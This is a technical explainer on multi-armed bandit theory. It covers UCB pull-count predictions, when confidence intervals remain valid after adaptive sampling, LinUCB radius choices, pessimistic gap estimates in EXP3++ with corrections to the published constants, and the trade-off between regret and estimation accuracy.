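A proved bound can be much larger than the quantity it bounds. *UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) derives an equation for the pull counts themselves.

Their starting point is that the algorithm keeps the upper bounds level. Each pull of the arm with the highest bound tends to lower that bound, until another arm's is higher. Late in a run, all the bounds are therefore close to some common value U. If every average were exactly equal to its mean, an arm's count n(a) would satisfy μ(a) + √(2 ln T / n(a)) = U, or

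n(a) = 2 ln T / (U − μ(a))².

The counts must add up to T, so U is the solution of

Σ 2 ln T / (U − μ(a))² = T, summed over all arms.

The left-hand side falls as U rises, so there is exactly one solution above the best mean, and bisection finds it quickly. Han and colleagues write the same equation in terms of the best arm's count instead of U.

For the example, 2 ln T is 18.42 and the solution is U = 0.7453. U exceeds the means of A, B and C by 0.0453, 0.1453 and 0.3453. Dividing 18.42 by the squares of these differences gives about 8,970 pulls of A, 870 of B and 155 of C. The regret is about 134, with about 87 from B and 46 from C, compared with the proved bound of about 980.

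The proved bound is so much larger for two reasons. First, it allows B's average to be too high by a full radius. An average of hundreds of pulls is usually close to the true mean, so the agent typically pulls B only rarely once B's radius is around the gap, instead of half the gap. This accounts for a factor of four. Second, A's upper bound is still 0.045 above A's mean at the end of the run, and B's upper bound has to reach that higher level, not just A's mean. This accounts for most of another factor of two, which disappears in longer runs as A's radius shrinks.

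Han and colleagues assume normally distributed reward noise with the same standard deviation σ for every arm, so their theorem about expected regret doesn't strictly apply to the example, where rewards are 0 or 1. They believe a weaker form holds more generally. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, proved that the pull counts approach the solution of the same equation for a much wider class of rewards, including all rewards between 0 and 1. Their result describes typical runs as T grows and doesn't establish how much the rare bad runs add to the average regret.

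The theorem also allows a large error in runs of ordinary length. It bounds the relative error of the predicted regret by an unspecified constant times a quantity that shrinks roughly like √(ln ln T / ln T). With σ = 0.5, that quantity is about 0.34 for the example at 10,000 rounds and still 0.30 at a million. The evidence that the equation is accurate at this scale comes from simulations in which Han and colleagues ran UCB 1,000 times on two arms with σ = 0.1, for 3,000 rounds and gaps between 0.01 and 0.25. The average regret followed the equation closely throughout.

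### When the logarithmic formula is accurate

For normal rewards, the Lai–Robbins formula is Σ 2σ² ln T / Δ(a). The regret of an agent with the radius σ√(2 ln T / N) approaches it as T grows, if the gaps stay fixed. Han and colleagues show that the formula describes this agent's regret accurately only if every positive gap is well above σ√(K ln T / T). When the gaps are at that threshold, the formula implies 2T/K pulls of each worse arm, which is more than T rounds allow. For smaller gaps, the true regret can be arbitrarily many times smaller than the formula gives.

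In the simulated setting, the formula gives a regret of 16 at a gap of 0.01, while the equation gives about 5. At a gap of 0.25, they give 0.64 and 0.60 respectively.

The radius in the three-arm example corresponds to σ = 1, so the threshold is 0.053 at 10,000 rounds and 0.0064 at a million. B's gap of 0.1 is only about twice the first number, but almost sixteen times the second:

| Rounds | Pulls of B | Pulls of C | Regret from the equation | Regret from the formula, σ = 1 | Proved bound |
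|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 870 | 155 | 134 | 246 | 983 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,490 | 297 | 338 | 368 | 1,474 |

The formula with σ = 1 gives larger numbers than the 55 in the earlier table because σ = 1 overstates the noise in the rewards. The radius is also based on this overstated noise, so the agent explores more than it needs to.

Han and colleagues also use the equation to show that the √(ln T) in the worst-case bound is real, not just a weakness of the proof. For the least favourable gaps, UCB's regret is at least a constant times σ√(KT ln T). The constant they state, 1/√8 or about 0.35, is too large for two or three arms, where their own equation gives 0.23 and 0.34, but this doesn't affect the order of growth. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and the example's radius, the worst-case regret is about 180, compared with the general bound of 2,970, and occurs when two arms are each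 0.068 below the best. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), which studies agents that move through a sequence of states, attributes the same extra factor to a bonus with a fixed logarithm, which is larger than it needs to be.

The MOSS algorithm removes the factor by making the logarithm shrink as an arm is pulled more. Its radius is √(max(0, ln(T/(KN))) / N). For three arms and 10,000 rounds, the radius after 100 pulls is 0.19, compared with 0.43 for UCB. It falls to zero once an arm has had a third of the rounds. MOSS's worst-case regret is of order √(KT), which is the best possible. However, its pull counts are less predictable than UCB's, which matters for later analysis of the data.

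### Ordinary confidence intervals on UCB data

A hospital that assigned treatments with a bandit algorithm will probably want to report how well each treatment worked. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √N and N is the number of patients who received the treatment. It assumes the average is approximately normally distributed around the true mean, which holds for a fixed number of independent draws. With a bandit algorithm, N depends on the rewards, so there is no general reason to trust the interval.

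In long runs of UCB, the usual confidence interval for an arm's mean reward can be trusted. In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei identified a sufficient condition for such intervals to be valid, now called stability. A bandit algorithm is stable if, as T grows, each arm's pull count divided by some number gets close to 1 with high probability, where the number grows without limit and doesn't depend on the observed rewards. Khamaru and Zhang proved that UCB is stable, with the solution of the pull-count equation as that number.

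The tape of rewards from the proof of the radius helps explain why this is enough. B's average is the average of the first N cells on its tape, and N depends on what the cells contain. But if N is close to 870 in nearly every run, B's average is nearly the same as the average of the first 870 cells, which is an ordinary average of independent draws.

After 870 pulls, B's average has a standard error of 0.017, so its ordinary 95% interval is about ±0.033, much narrower than the agent's exploration radius of 0.145. The exploration radius has to hold for all arms and all rounds together, while the ordinary interval has to hold only for one arm at the end of the run. An analyst who stops the run early because the results look good still needs one of the wider bounds that hold for all rounds at once.

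Khamaru and Zhang's theorem holds under weak conditions on the arms. Several arms may be equally good, and those arms then get about the same number of pulls. The gaps may change with T, provided they grow more slowly than √(ln T). The number of arms may also grow with T, as long as it grows more slowly than any power of T and enough of the arms are close to the best.

Other algorithms fail the condition. Khamaru and Zhang simulated two arms with a mean of 0.3 each and normal noise, and compared UCB with an agent that explores at a fixed rate of ε = 0.1. Over 5,000 runs, the standardized average of the second arm was close to normally distributed under UCB but clearly not under the fixed-rate rule. Because the arms are identical, chance determines which has the better average, so under the fixed-rate rule an arm's share of the rounds may be small in one run and very large in the next.

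MOSS and its relatives have the same problem. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, proved that nine algorithms with the optimal √(KT) worst-case regret are unstable when the arms are identical. Late in a run, the radii of these algorithms are roughly a constant divided by √N. If one arm's average is then slightly too high and the others' are slightly too low, the algorithm can pull that arm in every remaining round, and the probability of this does not go to zero as T grows. UCB's radius is a growing multiple of 1/√N, so it eventually outweighs these errors in the averages. A multiplier well above √(2 ln ln T) is enough, because that is the scale on which averages fluctuate over a whole run.

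In Praharaj and Khamaru's simulations of two identical arms over 10,000 rounds, the ordinary confidence intervals contained the true mean much less often than they should have for all of these algorithms. Researchers do not yet know whether any algorithm based on upper bounds can be both stable and optimal in the worst case. For now, a designer has to choose between lower worst-case regret and simpler statistical analysis.

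The choice matters more when there are many unknown quantities. In the linear contextual bandit, the agent sees features of each option before choosing, and the mean reward is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) explains that, without stability or some other regularity, intervals for these weights must be wider than ordinary ones by a factor of order √(d ln T). A stable algorithm avoids this widening.

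The guarantee for UCB is also weak in short runs. Han and colleagues bound the distance between the distribution of an arm's average and a normal distribution, but the bound depends on the cube root of the slowly shrinking error quantity above, so it is uninformative at 10,000 rounds. In their simulations, however, the intervals contained the true means about as often as they should have, for both arms and across a range of confidence levels. These simulations used two arms, σ = 0.1, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.03, about seven times the threshold for the logarithmic formula.

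### Whether the radius must be a valid bound

The regret proof relies on the true means lying inside the intervals. An agent whose only goal is high reward might still do better with a smaller radius.

Halving the radius to √(ln T / (2N)) in the pull-count equation reduces the predicted pulls of B from 870 to 310 and the regret from 134 to 44. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then limits each bound's probability of failure at a single count only to 1/T, so a plain union bound over up to T counts no longer gives a useful guarantee. Han and colleagues' theorem still covers this radius if the noise is normal with σ = 0.5.

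Much smaller radii do harm that is easy to miss. If the radius is γσ/√N, the typical regret in a long run still follows the equation when γ grows slightly faster than √(ln ln T), but the expected regret follows it only if γ is not much below √(2 ln T). With γ = (ln ln T)^0.51, the regret of a typical run grows very slowly, like (ln ln T)^1.02, while the expected regret grows at least as fast as ln T. The difference comes from rare runs in which the agent abandons the best arm for a very long time, so a designer who tests a small radius on a few hundred runs may never see such a run.

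With a constant γ, the agent can get stuck permanently. Suppose the radius is 0.5/√N and A's first pull gives 0, so A's upper bound is 0.5. If B has a mean of 0.6, there is a positive probability that its upper bound never falls to 0.5, in which case the agent never pulls A again. The regret is therefore linear, as it is for the greedy rule.

Two papers from 2026 find that a constant multiplier is nevertheless enough in some linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each action x is a list of d numbers, and its mean reward is the weighted sum θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, with unknown weights θ, so pulling one action also gives information about others. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the weights from all past rewards and picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus. The bonus is a multiplier α times a measure of how little the past actions reveal about x. The usual theory sets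 α to a value β of order √(d ln T) so that the true weights stay inside the confidence set throughout the run.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, show that any fixed α > 0 gives sublinear regret if the boundary of the action set is curved everywhere, with no flat faces or corners. A ball is the simplest case. With high probability the regret is at most of the order

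(M/m) × (α² + β²)/α × √(dT),

up to factors of ln ln T, where M/m (M here is not the best mean) measures how unevenly the set is curved and equals 1 for a ball. The bound gets worse as α approaches zero and the agent becomes greedy.

The curvature forces the agent to explore. On a ball, the best action points in the direction of the weights, so a small change in the weights the agent is aiming for slightly changes its action. In every round, the bonus pushes the action slightly towards less explored directions, whether or not the confidence set contains the true weights. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that the information about even the least explored direction then grows at least in proportion to √t. The squared error of the estimated weights therefore shrinks like 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

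On a curved action set, a small error in the chosen action causes only a small loss. In *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets*, Güçlü, Bose and Birge (2026) note that on a sphere the loss in a round is half the length of θ times the squared distance between the chosen action and the best one. The loss comes from the error in the estimated best action and from the agent's deliberate deviation from that estimate in order to learn. If the squared distance from each source is of order 1/√t in round t, the total loss over T rounds is of order √T. This argument does not require optimistic estimates. Güçlü and colleagues use it to prove regret of order √T ln T for variants of UCB and of Thompson sampling, which explores by choosing the best action for randomly drawn weights.

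The result fails when the action set has corners. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a two-dimensional diamond whose best corner gives a mean reward of 0.5. Another corner gives only 0.25 but is further from the centre, so it gets a larger bonus at the start. With α at most 3/16 and mild noise, the agent never chooses the best corner in about half of the runs, and so loses at least 0.25 per round in those runs. Once the worse corner has produced a few decent rewards, the bonus for the untried direction is too small to make the agent try it, and small changes in the estimated weights don't change the agent's choice.

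Like the diamond, the ordinary K-armed bandit doesn't have a curved action set. Its arms are separate points, so the agent can't shift its choice slightly from A towards B. The theorem for curved sets therefore doesn't justify using a constant multiplier when choosing among treatments or headlines.

On the curved sets themselves, the smaller radius can reduce regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran simulations on a ten-dimensional ball over 16,300 rounds, with 48 runs for each radius. The valid radius was β = 20. Regret was lowest at α = β/4, about 40% below its value at α = β, although the regret bound is about twice as large at α = β/4. The confidence set at α = β/4 failed to contain the true weights in about three quarters of the rounds.

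So a set that works well for choosing actions can fail to contain the true weights most of the time. An agent that used it to estimate how much worse one action is than another would be overconfident, even while its regret was low. The estimate at the centre of the set does improve, but its error is only guaranteed to shrink like t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for independent samples spread over all directions. This guarantee also uses the valid radius β, not α, so an agent that chooses actions with the smaller radius α must also compute β if it needs to know how accurate its estimates are.

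## Estimating a reward gap from the two bounds

The UCB algorithm chooses arms without computing a gap, but some users need to know the gap. A hospital, for example, may have to report how much better one treatment is than another. An agent that explores at random can also use an estimate of the gap to reduce its regret, by rarely trying an arm once it has evidence that the arm is much worse than the best. The upper and lower bounds together give an estimate of the gap that is almost never too large.

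### The pessimistic and the optimistic estimate

The pessimistic gap estimate of arm a is

D(a) = max(0, highest LCB among all arms − UCB(a)).

The gap estimate compares the lowest plausible value of the strongest arm with the highest plausible value of arm a. Seldin and Lugosi use losses, so they write it as arm a's lower bound minus the lowest upper bound of any arm.

The optimistic counterpart uses the opposite bounds:

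G(a) = max(0, highest UCB among the other arms − LCB(a)).

If all 2K bounds hold, the true gap lies between D(a) and G(a). With the radius √(ln(K t^α) / (2N)), they all hold in round t with probability at least 1 − 2/t^(α−1).

Suppose that at round 10,000 the agent has pulled A 5,000 times, B 3,000 times and C 2,000 times, and that each arm's average reward equals its true mean. With α = 3, ln(K t^α) is 28.7.

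| Arm | Average | Radius | LCB | UCB | Pessimistic estimate | True gap | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.646 | 0.754 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.069 | 0.531 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.315 | 0.485 | 0.162 | 0.3 | 0.438 |

The pessimistic estimate for C is the true gap minus the radii of A and C. For B it is zero because the intervals of A and B overlap, so the agent can't yet rule out that B is as good as A. A different split of the pulls wouldn't help, because even if A and B had 5,000 pulls each, their radii would add up to 0.107, more than the gap of 0.1.

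The optimistic estimate for A implies that the agent would lose at most 0.023 per round if it stopped exploring and pulled A forever, even though it has no proof that A is better than B.

The plain difference between the averages is a more accurate estimate. For A and C it has a standard error of about 0.013 with these pull counts, so it would usually fall between 0.27 and 0.33, but it is too high about half the time. The highest of several averages also tends to exceed the true mean of its arm, because luck partly determines which average is highest. An agent that explores less when it sees a large gap needs an estimate that is rarely too high, even if it is usually too low.

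### Why overestimates are rare

Suppose that D(a) is greater than Δ(a). Then D(a) is positive, so some other arm b has a lower bound that exceeds UCB(a) by more than M − μ(a). Since M is at least μ(b),

LCB(b) − UCB(a) > μ(b) − μ(a).

This is possible only if LCB(b) is above μ(b) or UCB(a) is below μ(a). An overestimate therefore requires at least one of K bounds to fail: the upper bound of arm a or the lower bound of one of the other K − 1 arms. Each fails with probability at most 1/(K t^(α−1)), so

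P(D(a) > Δ(a)) ≤ 1/t^(α−1).

At round 10,000 with α = 3, this is one in 100 million. The proof holds for any number of pulls, as long as the agent has pulled each arm at least once. An arm with few pulls has a wide interval, so its gap estimate is usually zero.

### How many pulls a useful estimate needs

An estimate that is always zero would also satisfy that bound, so the agent needs to know when D(a) is large enough to be useful. Assume that the best arm's upper bound and arm a's lower bound hold. The best arm's lower bound is its upper bound minus two radii, so it is at least M − 2r(best). In the same way, UCB(a) is at most μ(a) + 2r(a). It follows that

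D(a) ≥ Δ(a) − 2r(a) − 2r(best).

In the example, the estimate for C fell short by only one radius for each arm because the averages were exactly right. The inequality also covers the case where both averages are wrong by a full radius in the unfavourable direction.

The estimate is at least half the gap if both radii are at most Δ(a)/8, which requires 32 ln(K t^α) / Δ(a)² pulls of each of the two arms. Once t is at least K, the logarithm is at most (α + 1) ln t. It is therefore enough to have

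β ln t / (2Δ(a)²) pulls of each, with β = 64(α + 1).

For α = 3, β is 256. To guarantee half of C's gap at round 10,000, the agent would need about 13,100 pulls each of A and C, which is more than the run allows. If the averages equal the true means, about 2,550 pulls of each are enough.

### Where the pulls come from

Seldin and Lugosi guarantee these pulls through random exploration. In every round the agent reserves for arm a the probability

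ε(a) = min{1/(2K), ½√(ln K / (tK)), β ln t / (t D(a)²)}.

The last expression is the gap-based rate, and the other two are caps on it. When D(a) is zero, the gap-based rate is infinite and a cap applies. The agent can use any rule to distribute the remaining probability. Seldin and Lugosi use EXP3++, an algorithm for both stochastic and adversarial bandits, but their proof of the gap estimate doesn't depend on that choice.

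The proof shows that by a late round t, the agent has almost certainly pulled both the best arm and any given worse arm a often enough.

1. **There is no overestimate.** In round s, D(a) exceeds Δ(a) with probability at most 1/s^(α−1). The proof needs this not to happen in any round from tΔ(a)²/ln t to t. With α = 3, adding up the probabilities gives at most 2 ln t / (tΔ(a)²). The same limit applies to the best arm, whose estimate should stay at zero.
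2. **Exploration stays high.** Let p = β ln t / (tΔ(a)²). In rounds before tΔ(a)²/ln t, the estimate is at most 1, so the gap-based rate is at least β ln s / s, which is greater than p. In later rounds the estimate is at most Δ(a), so the rate is at least β ln s / (sΔ(a)²), which is also at least p because ln s / s falls as s grows. The caps are smallest in round t, and if t is large enough they are still above p. The best arm's estimate is zero in the later rounds, so only the caps limit its exploration.
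3. **Pulls accumulate.** The agent pulls each of the two arms with probability at least p in every round, so the expected number of pulls is at least tp = β ln t / Δ(a)². The chance that an arm gets less than half of this is at most exp(−tp/8), which is at most t^(−32) for β = 256. The proof uses the same exponential method as Hoeffding's inequality, and it works even though the probability in each round depends on earlier rewards.
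4. **The radii shrink.** Half of that number is β ln t / (2Δ(a)²), which makes both radii at most Δ(a)/8 and the estimate at least half the gap.

Adding the failure probabilities of these steps gives

P(D(a) < Δ(a)/2) ≤ 4(ln t / (tΔ(a)²))^(α−2) + 2/(K t^(α−1)) + 2/t^(β/8).

The limit on overestimates holds for any pull counts, so the proof is not circular, even though the pulls and the estimates depend on each other.

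### Why overestimating is the worse error

If the estimate is half the true gap, the gap-based rate is four times as high as with the true gap. The agent then pulls the arm more than necessary, which adds regret. The extra pulls also shrink the arm's radius and raise the estimate, which corrects the error.

The caps limit the regret from forced exploration even if the gap estimate stays at zero throughout. Over t rounds, forced exploration takes at most about √(tK ln K) rounds across all K arms. For the three arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 180 rounds, or 60 per arm, and adds about 24 to the regret.

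When an agent overestimates an arm's gap, it collects less of the data that could correct the estimate. Suppose that late in a long run, a series of low rewards raises D(A) to 0.2, although A is the best arm. The agent then explores A less, so A's average hardly changes and the false estimate can last a long time. If the rest of the agent's strategy has also moved to B, the agent loses 0.1 in almost every round. The ln t in the radius slowly widens A's interval and eventually brings the estimate back to zero, but the loss may be large by then.

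The same asymmetry appears when a person acts on the estimate. Suppose a clinical trial drops a treatment as soon as the pessimistic estimate of its reward gap is positive. An underestimate prolongs the trial and gives more patients the worse treatment, while an overestimate can remove the best treatment from the trial, which then collects no more data on it.

### The constants in the published result

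Seldin and Lugosi's statement has three small errors, none of which changes the structure of the result. One is that it bounds the probability that D(a) ≥ Δ(a), when the inequality should be strict, as it is above. The bound is correct for a worse arm, but the best arm has a gap of zero and an estimate that is never negative, so D(a) ≥ Δ(a) always holds for that arm.

The factor 4 in the bound on underestimates is missing in their version because of the wrong constant in their lemma on sums.

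The most important correction is to the round at which the guarantee starts. The proof needs ½√(ln K / (tK)) to be at least β ln t / (tΔ(a)²). Squaring both sides and solving for t gives

t ≥ 4Kβ²(ln t)² / (Δ(a)⁴ ln K).

Seldin and Lugosi print β instead of β². They also define the start as the first round that satisfies the condition, but round 1 satisfies it because ln 1 = 0. The start should be the round after which the condition always holds.

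Rouyer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, including Seldin, restate the result in *A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2022). Their calculation uses the last round at which the condition fails and includes β². For the best arm, they compare the estimate with the smallest positive gap, which fixes the problem with the inequality. But they keep the lemma's wrong constant, and the limit they state on overestimates is K times smaller than the one they prove.

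In their setting, pulling one arm can also reveal the rewards of others. The proof therefore uses the number of rewards the agent has seen from an arm, whether it pulled that arm or another.

For β = 256, K = 3 and C's gap of 0.3, the corrected condition holds from about 54 billion rounds onward, and the printed one from about 120 million. A website that ran one round for each of a million daily visitors would take almost 150 years to reach 54 billion. When the guarantee starts for C, the probability of an underestimate is at most about 2 in 100 million, so the main limitation is the long wait. For B, the guarantee starts after about six trillion rounds.

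The agent can rely on the guarantee against overestimates from the beginning, but in a run of ordinary length it has no advance guarantee that it will detect a gap. Still, the estimate becomes useful much earlier than the theorem guarantees. If the agent pulls A in nearly all rounds and C only through forced exploration at the cap, then after three million rounds it has pulled C about 1,050 times, and C's radius is 0.148. If the averages are close to the true means, the estimate is then about half of C's gap. The proof requires many more rounds because it allows for averages that are off by a full radius, assumes the lowest exploration rate in every round, and then halves the expected number of pulls.

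A designer who can accept more exploration can get a useful estimate sooner. If the agent divides its pulls equally among the three arms, it reaches the 32 ln(K t^α) / Δ² pulls required for C after about 35,000 rounds, and the estimate is then at least half the gap unless one of two bounds fails. The agent can't check whether it has made enough pulls because it doesn't know Δ, but it can compute D(a) and G(a) in any round and see how far apart they are.

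Because β is large, the estimates also have little effect on the agent's exploration at first. With three arms, the gap-based rate is above the cap for the first 270 million rounds, even if D(a) is 1. A designer who wants the estimates to affect exploration sooner has to choose a smaller β, for which the proof gives no guarantee.

### Why a plain UCB run can't certify a gap

An agent cannot get these estimates from an ordinary UCB run alone because of how UCB chooses arms. Suppose the agent uses the same radius for choosing arms and for estimating gaps. It pulls C only when C's upper bound is the highest. At that moment no arm's lower bound can be above C's upper bound, so D(C) is zero.

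The estimate can become positive only because C's upper bound falls after the pull. If all bounds hold, C's upper bound just before the pull is at least A's upper bound, which is at least M, and no lower bound ever exceeds M. Let N be the number of pulls of C after this one. The pull lowers C's average by at most 1/N and its radius by about r/(2N). Until the next pull of C,

D(C) ≤ about (1 + r/2)/N.

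In the 10,000-round run from the previous section, the agent pulls C about 155 times, so D(C) is at most 0.008, although the true gap is 0.3. The agent pulls B about 870 times, so D(B) is at most 0.0012. If the averages equal the true means, both estimates are zero, because all three upper bounds are close to 0.745 and A's lower bound is 0.655. In a run of a million rounds, the upper bounds are close to 0.705 and A's lower bound is 0.695, so the estimates are still zero. More data doesn't help, because the algorithm keeps the upper bounds level throughout.

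The run shows that A is close to the best arm. The optimistic estimate for A is about twice A's radius, or about 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. The agent can therefore prove that it loses little by pulling A, but it can't prove that B and C are worse.

The pull counts also contain information about the gaps. If the upper bounds are level, then μ(a) + r(a) is about M + r(best), and so

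Δ(a) ≈ r(a) − r(best).

At the end of the 10,000-round run, the radii are 0.045 for A, 0.146 for B and 0.345 for C. The radii of B and C exceed A's by 0.10 and 0.30, which are the true gaps. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) uses this relation to estimate rewards from the sequence of pulls alone. It takes the radii at the last round in which the agent pulled arm a and later returned to the best arm. An observer has to know the form of the radius the agent used. Without its constant, the estimated gaps are still right up to a common factor, which is enough to find that C's gap is three times B's.

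This gives a good point estimate, but unlike the pessimistic estimate, it doesn't limit the chance of an overestimate. For an arm with n pulls, the error is of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, which is about what an observer who saw the rewards could achieve. For C's 155 pulls, one standard error is about 0.04.

### Estimating with a smaller radius

The estimate is zero because the agent uses the same radius for choosing and estimating. Suppose instead that it estimates with radius r and chooses arms with a radius c times as large. When the upper bounds used for choosing are level, r(a) = Δ(a)/c + r(best). If the averages equal the true means, the pessimistic estimate is then

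D(a) = (1 − 1/c) Δ(a) − 2r(best),

or zero if this is negative. With c = 1 the first term vanishes. With c = 2 the estimate approaches half the gap as the best arm's radius shrinks.

The agent can get c above 1 by exploring more or by accepting a weaker guarantee. The algorithm in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2018) keeps the estimation radius valid and enlarges the exploration radius. With two arms, it stops when one arm's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, which is the same as the pessimistic estimate of the gap being positive. In a long run, the number of pulls of a worse arm grows in proportion to c², so c = 2 leads to about four times as much regret as c = 1.

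The difference is smaller in short runs. For the three arms over 10,000 rounds, with r as the radius for α = 3, the pull-count equation predicts a regret of 111 for c = 1 and 284 for c = 2. The extra regret at c = 2 gives the agent a gap estimate of about 0.065 for C, but its estimate for B is still zero.

Degenne and colleagues' guarantee on the time to a decision is proportional to (c² + 1)/(c − 1)² times a factor between 1 and 7, and it grows without bound as c approaches 1. They simulated two normally distributed arms with means 0 and 1, averaging over 1,000 runs. With a small c, the algorithm had less regret than a rule that pulls both arms equally often until it can decide, but took longer to decide.

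The other way is to leave the UCB run unchanged and estimate the gaps afterwards with a smaller radius. Han and colleagues show that ordinary confidence intervals for the arms' means are valid after a long UCB run. At the end of the 10,000-round run, a 95% interval for the difference between the means of A and C is about 0.3 ± 0.08, and for A and B it is about 0.1 ± 0.034. Both intervals exclude zero, while the pessimistic estimates from the exploration radius are zero.

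This works for an analyst who looks at the data once, at a time fixed in advance, but an agent that sets its exploration rate from the estimate in every round still needs the larger radius.

### Forced exploration and its price

The agent can also pull the worse arms more often than UCB would. For its pessimistic estimate of C's gap to reach half the true gap at round 10,000, it needs about 1,250 pulls of C, if A has about 7,900 pulls and the averages equal the true means. Those pulls add about 370 to the regret, compared with 46 in the plain UCB run. No allocation of the 10,000 rounds is enough to bring the estimate for B to half of B's gap.

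A simpler scheme explores at a rate that doesn't depend on the estimates. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) study agents that choose a combination of basic actions in each round, such as several changes to a website at once. In round t, the agent picks a combination uniformly at random with probability 1/(2t^q), where the designer sets q between 0 and ½. Otherwise it follows an algorithm that aims for high reward. When the agent sees only the total reward of a combination, they estimate the gaps from the random rounds alone, where earlier rewards don't influence the agent's choice.

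The table shows what the same scheme would do with the three arms over 10,000 rounds. The last column is the standard error of the estimated gap between A and C if the agent uses only the random rounds.

| q | Random rounds | Pulls per arm | Regret from random rounds | Standard error for C's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,667 | 667 | 0.016 |
| ¼ | 667 | 222 | 89 | 0.045 |
| ½ | 100 | 33 | 13 | 0.12 |

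Going from q = ½ to q = 0 multiplies the regret by 50 but divides the error by only about 7 (√50). The guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove for combinations also shrinks as 1/√(T^(1−q)).

No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Guo and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing arms and any estimator, there are two similar bandit problems such that the expected error for arm a is at least 1/(16√n) on one of them, where n is the expected number of pulls of a. If a is the worse of two arms, the regret R is Δ × n, so the error is at least of order √(Δ/R). Halving the error therefore takes four times as much regret. In their simulations with UCB on two arms, the squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the regret.

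An agent with logarithmic regret pulls a worse arm only about ln T / Δ² times, so its error for that arm is of order Δ/√(ln T). Squaring the length of the run, from 10,000 rounds to 100 million, reduces this error by only about 30%. At the other extreme, *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, a 2025 paper on experiments in which one person's treatment can affect other people's outcomes, proves that an error of order 1/√T forces regret proportional to T.

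Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, call a design Pareto optimal if reducing either its regret or its estimation error would increase the other. They give a condition that identifies such designs and an algorithm that can reach different points on the trade-off. The designer still has to decide how much regret to accept for a more accurate estimate of the gap.

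Identifying the better arm adds less regret than estimating the size of the gap. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) studies experiments that can end early, after which everyone else receives the chosen treatment. It finds that these experiments can be much shorter than those run by regret-minimizing algorithms, with a negligible effect on total regret.

This is probably because, once A has many more pulls than C, almost all the remaining uncertainty is about C, and further pulls of A add very little evidence. Suppose the agent wants a positive pessimistic estimate for C and uses the radius from round 10,000 throughout. If it pulls A 100 times as often as C, it needs about 193 pulls of C and 19,500 rounds in total. If it pulls A 25 times as often, it needs 230 pulls of C but only 6,000 rounds. The regret from C rises from 58 to 69, but the experiment takes less than a third as long.

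## Setting the exploration rate from an estimated gap

An opponent who knows the UCB rule and the past rewards can work out the agent's next pull. If the opponent also controls the rewards, it can put a 0 on that arm and a 1 on all the others, so the agent earns nothing. With three arms, always pulling the arm the agent pulled least would have earned a 1 in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the agent's regret averages at least two thirds per round. An agent that must cope with such rewards has to randomize its choices. EXP3 does this for adversarial bandits, and its descendant EXP3++ also uses the pessimistic gap estimate to decide how often to try each arm.

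### Exponential weights

EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire developed for the adversarial bandit, keeps a running estimate of each arm's total loss, where a loss is 1 minus a reward. The agent sees only one loss per round, so it estimates the totals by importance weighting. If it pulls arm a with probability p(a) and observes the loss ℓ, it adds ℓ/p(a) to that arm's total and nothing to the others. A loss on an arm it pulls one time in ten therefore counts tenfold. The expected addition to arm a's total is p(a) × ℓ/p(a) = ℓ, whatever the sequence of losses.

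If L(a) is the weighted total of arm a, the agent pulls a with probability

p(a) = exp(−ηL(a)) / Σ exp(−ηL(b)), summed over all arms b.

The learning rate η controls how quickly the agent moves away from an arm that has done badly. For a fixed η, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

ln K / η + ηKT/2.

The first term, ln K/η, comes from starting with equal probabilities. The second, ηKT/2, comes from the noise in the weighted losses. The expected square of arm a's weighted loss is p(a) × (ℓ/p(a))², which is at most 1/p(a). The proof weights each square by p(a), so the K arms together add at most K per round. Setting η = √(2 ln K / (KT)) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(2KT ln K). For three arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 257 for any sequence of rewards. If the agent doesn't know T, it can let η shrink as √(ln K / (tK)), and the bound becomes 2√(Kt ln K) in every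 round t.

EXP3 doesn't take advantage of easy problems, and its guarantee is no better when the rewards are stochastic with large gaps.

### EXP3++ line by line

Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, added a separate exploration rate for each arm to EXP3. In the 2017 version by Seldin and Lugosi, the agent first pulls each arm once. In every later round t it does the following:

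1. Compute the pessimistic gap estimate D(a) of each arm from the plain averages and pull counts.
2. Set each arm's exploration rate to ε(a) = min{1/(2K), ½√(ln K / (tK)), β ln t / (t D(a)²)}.
3. Compute the exponential weights q(a) from the weighted totals L(a), with η = ½√(ln K / (tK)).
4. Pull an arm at random, with probabilities p(a) = (1 − Σε) q(a) + ε(a).
5. Add ℓ/p(a) to the weighted total of the arm it pulled, ℓ to that arm's plain total, and 1 to its count.

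The agent therefore keeps two records of the same losses. It uses the weighted totals to choose arms and the plain averages to estimate gaps.

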